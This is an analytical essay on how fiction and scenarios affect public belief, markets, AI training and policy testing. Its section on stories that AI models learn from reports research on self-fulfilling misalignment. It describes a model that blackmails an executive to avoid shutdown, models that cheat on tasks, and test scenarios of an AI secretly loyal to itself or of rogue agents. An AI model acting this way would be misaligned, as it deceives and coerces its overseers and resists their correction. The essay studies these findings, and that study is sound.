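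Kirkwood (2012), in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*, reports that the story sold over 80,000 copies as a sixpenny booklet in June alone, and another 30,000 in July. Publishers abroad translated it into at least half a dozen languages, and British writers produced about twenty replies, in many of which the Germans lost. The Times called the story the start of a new panic and commissioned its own version. It remarked that one imaginary history is as good an argument as another, which is a fair objection to any story offered as evidence.

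Gladstone, the prime minister, attacked the story in a speech at Whitby. He complained that such follies made Britain ridiculous abroad, and told his working-class audience that the result was "the spending of more and more of your money". He was evidently worried that the story would persuade its readers.

There is some evidence that Chesney's story changed beliefs. In 1872 Philip Muntz, an MP in Gladstone's Liberal Party, told Parliament that publications like it had stimulated a panic the year before. Another Liberal MP, William Vernon Harcourt, declared an invasion impossible and said he was more afraid of being run over by a cab than killed by a German. In a lecture that May he claimed that the British army had needed 400 transport ships to invade the Crimea in 1854. Two days later The Times, which had been on Harcourt's side, rebuked him for dismissing the need for a second line of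 defence. The next day it printed a letter from a Royal Engineers officer giving the official figures, which were less than a quarter of Harcourt's.

But the German victory over France would have frightened people even without Chesney's story. The alarm was also brief. According to Clarke, sales of the story had collapsed by the end of September 1871, and the British had begun to forget the episode by the following April.

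Kirkwood goes further and traces the idea for an army exercise to the story. In September 1871 the army held manoeuvres on the hills west of Dorking, with about 18,000 men attacking just under 10,000. His evidence is mainly the date and the place, but Prussia's success was reason enough to hold the exercise, and the attackers used a Prussian formation. He also notes that by 1903 the government had built thirteen forts to defend London, three of them overlooking the fictional battlefield, though he accepts that the story cannot be directly linked to forts finished a generation later. Britain did not adopt conscription in these years, although Clarke takes the need for it to be the story's main lesson.

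Enthusiasts have claimed much more for the story. In 1915 the American publisher George Haven Putnam wrote that it had been enough to create Britain's Volunteer Force. But the force dates from 1859, before the story was published, and Chesney's narrator serves in it.

The story almost certainly did not prevent an invasion, because there is no sign that one was coming. Clarke explains that Chesney picked Germany only because no other power could conceivably have tried to invade, and that Britain and Germany stayed on good terms until the Germans began building a large fleet in 1898.

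### The attraction of the first blow

Chesney had many imitators, who together may have mattered more than he did. Freedman's *The Future of War* (2017) covers 150 years of writing about wars to come. He finds that most of the writers wanted governments to do something, such as spend more on the army, settle a dispute or ban a weapon, and that they seldom set out to predict. Many used the same plot, in which a cunning enemy surprises "feckless Western countries" that are not ready to fight (Freedman, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War*). The plot appears in works from Chesney's to *Ghost Fleet*, a recent novel about a Chinese attack.

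Freedman also finds a persistent search for a knockout blow that would end a war quickly. Writers found the idea promising when their own side struck and terrifying when the enemy did. They gave far less thought to what would happen if the first blow failed, when alliances, industry and the public's willingness to suffer would begin to count. Prussia met this problem in 1870, when it captured the French emperor at Sedan but the French formed a new government and fought on for months. According to The Economist's *The best-laid plans*, the writers and generals who learned from Prussia's success paid little attention to this continued resistance.

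According to *The Future of War* (2017), The American Interest's review of the book, Freedman concludes that history justifies neither the fear of first blows nor the hopes people place in them. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* quotes him as saying that people took failed first blows as lessons in "how the unwary might get caught", not as evidence that aggression was foolish.

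Freedman believes that the way people imagined future wars affected how they fought them. If he is right, these stories mattered most by shaping the sort of war that generals prepared for, as with Germany's 1914 plan to beat France in six weeks. But the generals already knew about the battle of Sedan, and it may have inspired both the novels and the war plans. In that case, the fiction shows what people believed but did not cause those beliefs.

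Some AI stories also depend on a knockout blow. In Aschenbrenner's essays, even a short lead in superintelligence is decisive. Freedman's history doesn't show that this is wrong, because superintelligence might be different, as nuclear weapons were. But people have wrongly claimed that many earlier weapons would be decisive, so the burden of proof should be on those who now claim it of superintelligence.

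### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. It is a fictional memo from June 2028, in which AI has exceeded every expectation and companies have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Unemployment passes 10%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls to 3,500 (Turakhiya, 2026, *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*), which would roughly halve share prices. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, counted 24.4 million views of the scenario on X.

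Share prices fell the next day. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, reports that the Dow Jones lost over 800 points and closed at the day's low, and that only 27% of stocks rose. He considered the scenario the main reason, although its authors had clearly stated that it was not a prediction.

Others gave the Citrini scenario a smaller role in the market's fall. TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* said the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs. It agreed that these had hurt the market, but thought fear of AI had hurt it more. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the fall may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and added that AI had already set off several waves of selling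 over the previous year. Earlier that month the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America. Fortune (2026) put the essay's views at 85 million.

Investors therefore had at least three reasons to sell, and a fall in the whole market doesn't show which ones mattered. A better test would compare the companies that the scenario described as victims with similar companies it did not mention. If the first group fell much further, tariffs would be an unlikely explanation.

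Even if the scenario caused the entire fall, it may not have changed anyone's beliefs much. Suppose investors had thought there was a 2% chance that shares would halve, and the scenario raised this to 4%. Their expected loss would rise by 1% of the value of their shares (0.02 × 50%), so prices should drop by about 1%. Investors would still think the crisis very unlikely, and some may not have believed in it at all. A trader who thinks the scenario is nonsense but expects others to panic will sell before they do, just as a saver who trusts her bank may join a run on it.

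Citrini's founder said he would never have released the piece for free if he had known it could move the market, according to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026). He thought investors had become extremely sensitive to the subject, which is plausible, since the same text would probably have had little effect in a calmer month. Within days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the firm's view that the real crisis is ignorance of basic economics.

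The reports from that week show at most that a story made some people sell shares. They are not evidence that it made the crisis it described more or less likely. A bad day for shares is much less serious than mass unemployment, and the crisis was not supposed to be in full swing until 2028. The story might help to fulfil itself if frightened companies stopped hiring and frightened households stopped spending. It might also defeat itself if investors became reluctant to pay for more AI or if governments made unemployment benefits more generous.

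### Stories that AI models learn from

AI models learn from stories, as the bank's depositors and Citrini's readers did, and a model might come to behave like the AI in those stories.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant by training it on good answers and rewarding the responses they prefer. A model that has only been pretrained will respond to the instruction "You are an AI assistant" by continuing the text as it predicts an AI assistant would. If most of the AIs in its training text lie, seize power and resist being switched off, it may produce that behaviour. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

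Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of the same model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The first version was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human minds as evil, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents described AIs behaving badly in dangerous situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

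The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad but tempting for an AI that wanted power or survival. They based one question on a passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose whether to make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used another 1,503 questions to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover.

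| What the model read | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good AIs had by far the larger effect, and it carried over to the held-back questions. The evidence on stories about bad AIs is much weaker. They raised the rate of bad choices by six points on the covered questions, from 45% to 51%, and not at all on the held-back ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so neither rate shows a clear preference for bad choices. The six-point difference could also be partly luck, because each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip and the researchers trained only one of each kind. The comparison with filtered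 text suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as frightening stories.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on stories about good AIs. The model pretrained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one pretrained only on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. However, when they added the stories about bad AIs only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

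These were multiple-choice questions, and the models were too weak for realistic tasks. Anthropic has studied larger models in more elaborate tests. In one, an AI that monitors a fictional company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4 used the affair to threaten him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry did similar things. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers saying that the model most likely learned this "through science fiction stories".

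Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that training on situations very similar to the tests stopped most of the blackmail but did not improve the model's behaviour in a broader assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, worked better, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results. Versions of a small Claude model that behaved better at the start of this stage still behaved better at the end.

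Anthropic's results are good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail. A remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Anthropic also has an interest in an explanation that puts some of the blame on fiction writers.

### Whether warnings should stop

If AI models learn from stories, writing about AI disasters may make those disasters more likely. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responded to this concern on its blog before these two studies came out. It argued that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude seems to share its makers' interest in animal welfare, although most of the people whose writing it learned from care less about it.

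The reply also discussed an earlier Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues. They trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks to get a high score, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more. But the researchers had added the documents in a separate round of training, which made them far more prominent than a few stories scattered through the internet. Every kind of post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour cut the cheating sharply. The project concluded that the effect is real but occurs only when the text is very prominent and there is little later training to correct it.

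It added that any one scenario is "a drop in the ocean", and the arithmetic supports this. A story of 30,000 words is about 40,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of artificial documents to the main part of pretraining, equal in length to 125,000 such stories, and the documents that showed AI behaving badly still had only a small effect. A popular scenario also leads to articles, summaries and arguments, but not on that scale. The argument is less convincing when applied to everything people have written about dangerous AI, which is the text the filtering experiment removed.

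The 2026 results are also some evidence against the claim that pretraining matters little. After identical post-training, Tice and colleagues' models still differed by 25 percentage points depending on their pretraining data. The post-training was simpler than what leading companies use and aimed mostly at other problems, such as users asking for dangerous information. More thorough training might or might not have closed the gap.

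A reader of the project's post raised the better objection that an AI may fall back on the characters it learned in pretraining when it meets a situation unlike anything in post-training. Tan and Evans (2026) offer some indirect support in *Conditional misalignment*, a study of models that become broadly badly behaved after training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code. Mixing good examples with the bad ones can make such a model look safe in standard tests, but models whose training mix contained only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to answer in a format that resembled code. The study concerns bad examples, not frightening stories, but it shows that a model can pass standard tests and still have a fault that the right cue brings out.

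*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a related worry from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Today's models mostly act as helpful chatbots, and the internet now contains plenty of examples of harmless ones. A future model might see itself as a superhuman AI, and nearly everything written about those is much darker. If so, the problem could grow as AI improves, and experiments on small models would underestimate it. This is a conjecture, because nobody has a superhuman AI to test.

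None of this is a strong reason to stop writing warnings. Frightening scenarios can help people prepare, and companies can choose what their models are trained on. AI Futures Project suggests leaving such stories out of the training data, or telling models to disregard them. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding many documents about AIs that behave well works better. Many of their documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, explains why it is wrong and decides against it. Filtered training text contains few examples of such a choice.

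## Using scenarios to test policies

Whoever writes a scenario decides how everybody in it behaves, so almost any policy can succeed on paper. Suppose a minister wants to ban companies from paying ransoms to hackers. In one scenario she passes the ban, the hackers stop making money, and they leave her country alone. In another, a hospital that has lost its patient records pays anyway and tells nobody because it has broken the law, so the police lose their best source of information about the hackers. The first scenario can be used to argue for the ban, but the minister learns from the second how the ban could fail and that hospitals need a safe way to report an attack.

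Most published AI scenarios that contain a policy argue for it. One example is Plan A, the AI 2027 team's proposed agreement to delay superintelligence. The launch post, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the individual authors gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening. They also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, or roughly 6% a year. He objects that a stress test of a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

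The objection is only partly fair. A plan's design can be tested without knowing whether anyone will adopt it, and governments might suddenly want such a plan after a disaster. But a test that starts after everyone has agreed skips the stage where this plan seems most likely to fail. A reader commenting on the launch post pointed out that Plan A assumes American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The same reader noted that the US government never simply takes over the AI companies in Plan A, although Aschenbrenner expected something close to that.

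### From Herman Kahn to Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND, made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s and 1960s. The word came from the film industry, where it meant the outline of a screenplay. Kahn described how a nuclear war might begin and what each side might do next, partly to make people consider a war they called unthinkable.

The oil company Shell later adapted the method for business. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two 1985 articles in the Harvard Business Review. His team's first scenarios only combined high and low values for things nobody could predict, such as the oil price, and gave managers nothing to act on. So the team studied what each oil-exporting government wanted. Oil companies were counting on these governments to pump more every year, but no big exporter had both the oil and a strong reason to sell more of it.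 Countries with plenty of oil, such as Saudi Arabia, could not usefully spend much more money, and those that could, such as Iran, had less oil to spare.

In 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's managers with several possible futures. Some included a sudden rise in the oil price. In another, business carried on as usual, which the team showed would take several miracles at once. Managers who had treated steady growth as the safe assumption now had to defend it. Wack cared more about changing how managers saw the world than about predicting when the price would rise. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output during a war with Israel, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled.

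There are good reasons to doubt that scenarios helped Shell as much as is usually claimed, including in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which says they helped the company do much better than its competitors. The best-known account is by Wack, who ran the programme, and even he wrote that at first no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios. Shell also owned less Middle Eastern oil than BP, so it lost less when governments there took over the oilfields. The insight behind the scenarios came from studying the exporters' interests, and Wack could have put it in a short memo, though managers might have found a memo easier to ignore.

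### Scenario scrutiny

Shell imagined several futures to prepare for whatever might come. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, proposes using one detailed future to examine a single policy. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that people with a proposal write out, step by step, a plausible future in which it is in force. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story would do better by acting differently.

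Writing a scenario can test the goal of beating China to AGI. The project quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines that America wins, China declares an emergency, and a Chinese AGI is a year away. During that year, America could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence, or wait and enjoy the economic growth. Someone writing the scenario has to choose what America does, a choice that people can avoid by saying only that America must win the race.

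The team also found a problem with its own plan. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer, then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

Many proposals are too modest to save the world by themselves. For these, the project suggests that writers describe the future they expect, then add the policy and see what changes. If nothing does, they can look for a future in which the policy matters and ask how much the story had to change to get there. The project's example is legal liability. In the AI 2027 story, a law that makes companies pay for harm would hardly affect OpenBrain's choice between keeping a suspect AI and losing its lead to China. The same law could matter a great deal if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because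 the courts would still be working afterwards.

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that leaders such as Trump don't follow their countries' interests, so a story in which everybody acts sensibly is a poor guide. The project replied that it used this assumption only as a check. A plan may depend on a president acting against his interests, but its author should then argue that he will.

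A more serious weakness is that the test is easy to pass. The project treats it as a red flag if a policy's supporters can't write a plausible future in which it solves the hard problems, but accepts that writing one doesn't prove the policy good. Supporters who write the whole story also choose their opponents' moves, so an inventive writer could make a bad policy look workable. The test would be harder if someone who disliked the policy wrote the opponents' part.

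### An illustration: a rule on reporting dangerous capabilities

In an invented example, a country passes a law requiring AI companies to tell a regulator within 15 days of finding that a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. The law's supporters expect a company to find and report such a capability, the regulator to warn banks and power companies, and the model to go on sale a month later with better safeguards.

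Alder, the leading company, finishes training a model in January, and its engineers start using it at once. The safety team doesn't test it until March, shortly before release, when the model breaks into three of ten practice networks. The 15 days for reporting begin only then, although the model has been in use inside the company for two months. A company that never tests its models would have nothing to report. The law therefore needs to say when companies must test, and to cover models that only their own staff use.

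The tester thinks three networks out of ten is dangerous. Her manager, whose bonus depends on the release date, says the practice networks were badly defended. The law leaves this judgement to the company, so the lawyers order more tests, which take three weeks. Alder would have less room to argue if it had to report the results however it interpreted them, and if the tester could go to the regulator without risking her job.

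Alder reports in April and delays the release by a month, which costs it $200 million. Its rival, Birch, releases a similar model without testing it for hacking and signs up some of Alder's customers. Next time, Alder's directors will compare the cost of reporting with the cost of silence. If the fine is $10 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, silence costs $2 million on average. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine were more than $1 billion (200 million ÷ 0.2). A better remedy might be to make every company with a comparable model run the same test as soon as one of them reports a problem. Birch would then face the same delay, and Alder would lose fewer customers by reporting.

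The regulator has twelve staff and no computers that can run Alder's model, so it has to take the company's word. It can fine a company for reporting late, but it can't stop a release. It warns the banks, but only those that repair their systems in time are safer when criminals start using Birch's model in May. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that every concrete scenario settles who may decide and who can overrule them, often without the writer noticing, and in this one nobody outside Alder can overrule the company.

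The supporters could fix most of these faults while the law is still a draft. They might also decide that the regulator needs more power than they had planned, which would make the proposal a different and more controversial law.

### Letting other people play the opponent

A writer who decides every actor's moves is seldom surprised by them, but in a tabletop exercise other people choose the opponents' moves. The AI Futures Project, which used such exercises in writing AI 2027, values them partly because each player pursues the goals of one role.

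Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. Two teams played governments and two played technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two actions, such as passing a law or spying on a rival, and divided its research effort. No team knew what the others had chosen until the facilitator worked out the results, sometimes by rolling a die.

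The facilitators found twelve recurring patterns. Spying was widespread, and teams that had neglected their security often learned late in the game that someone had stolen their models or research. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one side was clearly ahead, the other sometimes attacked to stop it from using what it had built. In about a third of the later games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because it needed chips. Agreements were hard to reach, and teams could easily cheat on them. Governments mostly reacted to the previous crisis.

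No team chose to delay using its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the arguments for caution. But a real chief executive would have much more to fear than a player in a game, so the finding is better evidence of how strong the pressure to race feels than of what a company would do. Players did sometimes pause development earlier in the game, and the facilitators found that those games often ended better.

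The facilitators' evidence has other limits. Their written records cover only 17 of the 43 games. They helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. They also deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to.

RAND runs shorter exercises for people closer to government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading.

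The uncertainty about who had attacked mattered because the possible answers called for opposite policies. If China had attacked, the participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They looked for steps that made sense in both cases, such as protecting power and water systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They also thought the government would need AI companies' expertise and network owners' information. The twelve regulators in the illustration would recognise this dependence.

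Similar exercises have covered other topics and involved other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins when a virus designed with AI escapes. In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and the government's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise that became the basis for CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

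### Ten endings from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used several futures at once, as Shell had. Its *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. In Plateau, a fictional company bets on a huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave, but cheap and useful AI spreads widely. If it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a similar model, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms shops and local governments. A European minister who wants to support freely downloadable models can see her policy work in one ending and backfire in the other.

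CFG built the set between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 factors that might change important decisions and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts from universities, governments and civil society then criticised the drafts. CFG excluded people who worked directly for the industry.

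The combinations CFG discarded matter as much as the ones it kept. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between America and China unless AI speeds up AI research, because it thought AI would not otherwise become a national security priority. But governments can race over a mistaken belief, as the missile gap showed. CFG also left out futures in which very powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, calling them plausible but less relevant to policymakers. Someone using the scenarios to test a ban on publishing such models would therefore never see a case where the ban was unnecessary.

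CFG decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each ending. But without probabilities, readers may judge a policy by simply counting the endings in which it works. Suppose a policy works in eight of the ten. If all ten are equally likely, it has an 80% chance of working. If the two in which it fails have a combined probability of 60%, its chance is only 40%. The likelihoods can also change while the set of scenarios stays the same. In Plateau, progress in AI had stalled further by late 2026. Real progress did not stall that year, but a reader counting endings would still give Plateau the same weight as the others.

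### Whether the exercises help

People who play these games and review these scenarios tend to know one another. Intelligence Rising found its players largely by word of mouth, and all five of its conference games took place at meetings of effective altruists, who worry more than most people about AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the AI 2027 team, were among CFG's twenty experts. If several exercises all end in a race with China, the reason may be only that they drew on the same people.

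CFG's choice of questions shows how an assumption can enter scenarios unnoticed. CFG dropped the speed of AI adoption from its questions because it thought this depended largely on other factors, such as what the systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think nearly the opposite, that adoption would stay slow even if capabilities improved quickly. None of the nine questions distinguishes between these views. Wack made Shell's managers examine the future in which nothing much changed, whereas CFG told its readers that no such future existed.

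There may be no controlled evidence that any of these exercises improves decisions. The Intelligence Rising facilitators report big changes in players' beliefs, but describe them as their own impressions and say a separate study using surveys and interviews is under way. RAND's notetakers recorded what participants wanted to have ready, not whether they later made better choices. A fair test would randomly assign officials to play a game or read a briefing of the same length. A few months later, everyone would face a new crisis, and judges who didn't know who had played would score their decisions. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of these simulations, so it could probably find enough participants.

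A good exercise can also be wasted if nobody acts on its findings in time. In 2019 American health officials rehearsed a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise, called Crimson Contagion, showed that agencies were confused about who was in charge. Covid arrived within months, before anybody had fixed the problem. British officials had foreseen much of what went wrong in Iraq, but no one had the job of planning for it.

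Freedman's account of scripts makes the best case for the exercises. He expects strategists to know their first move and improvise after that, and the RAND participants worked in much this way when they looked for steps that would help no matter who had attacked. But a rehearsed story can become a stored script. An official who has played only the rogue-AI game may blame a rogue AI for an attack that China launched. Playing the same opening with a different culprit each time would help, as would deciding in advance what should make officials abandon the script. Sarma and colleagues suggest such triggers for planners who expect AI to advance slowly, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. A regulator could rehearse its reporting rule in the same way, by settling whom it would call in the first two days after a company reports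 and which test results would make it ask for more authority, and leaving the following weeks open.
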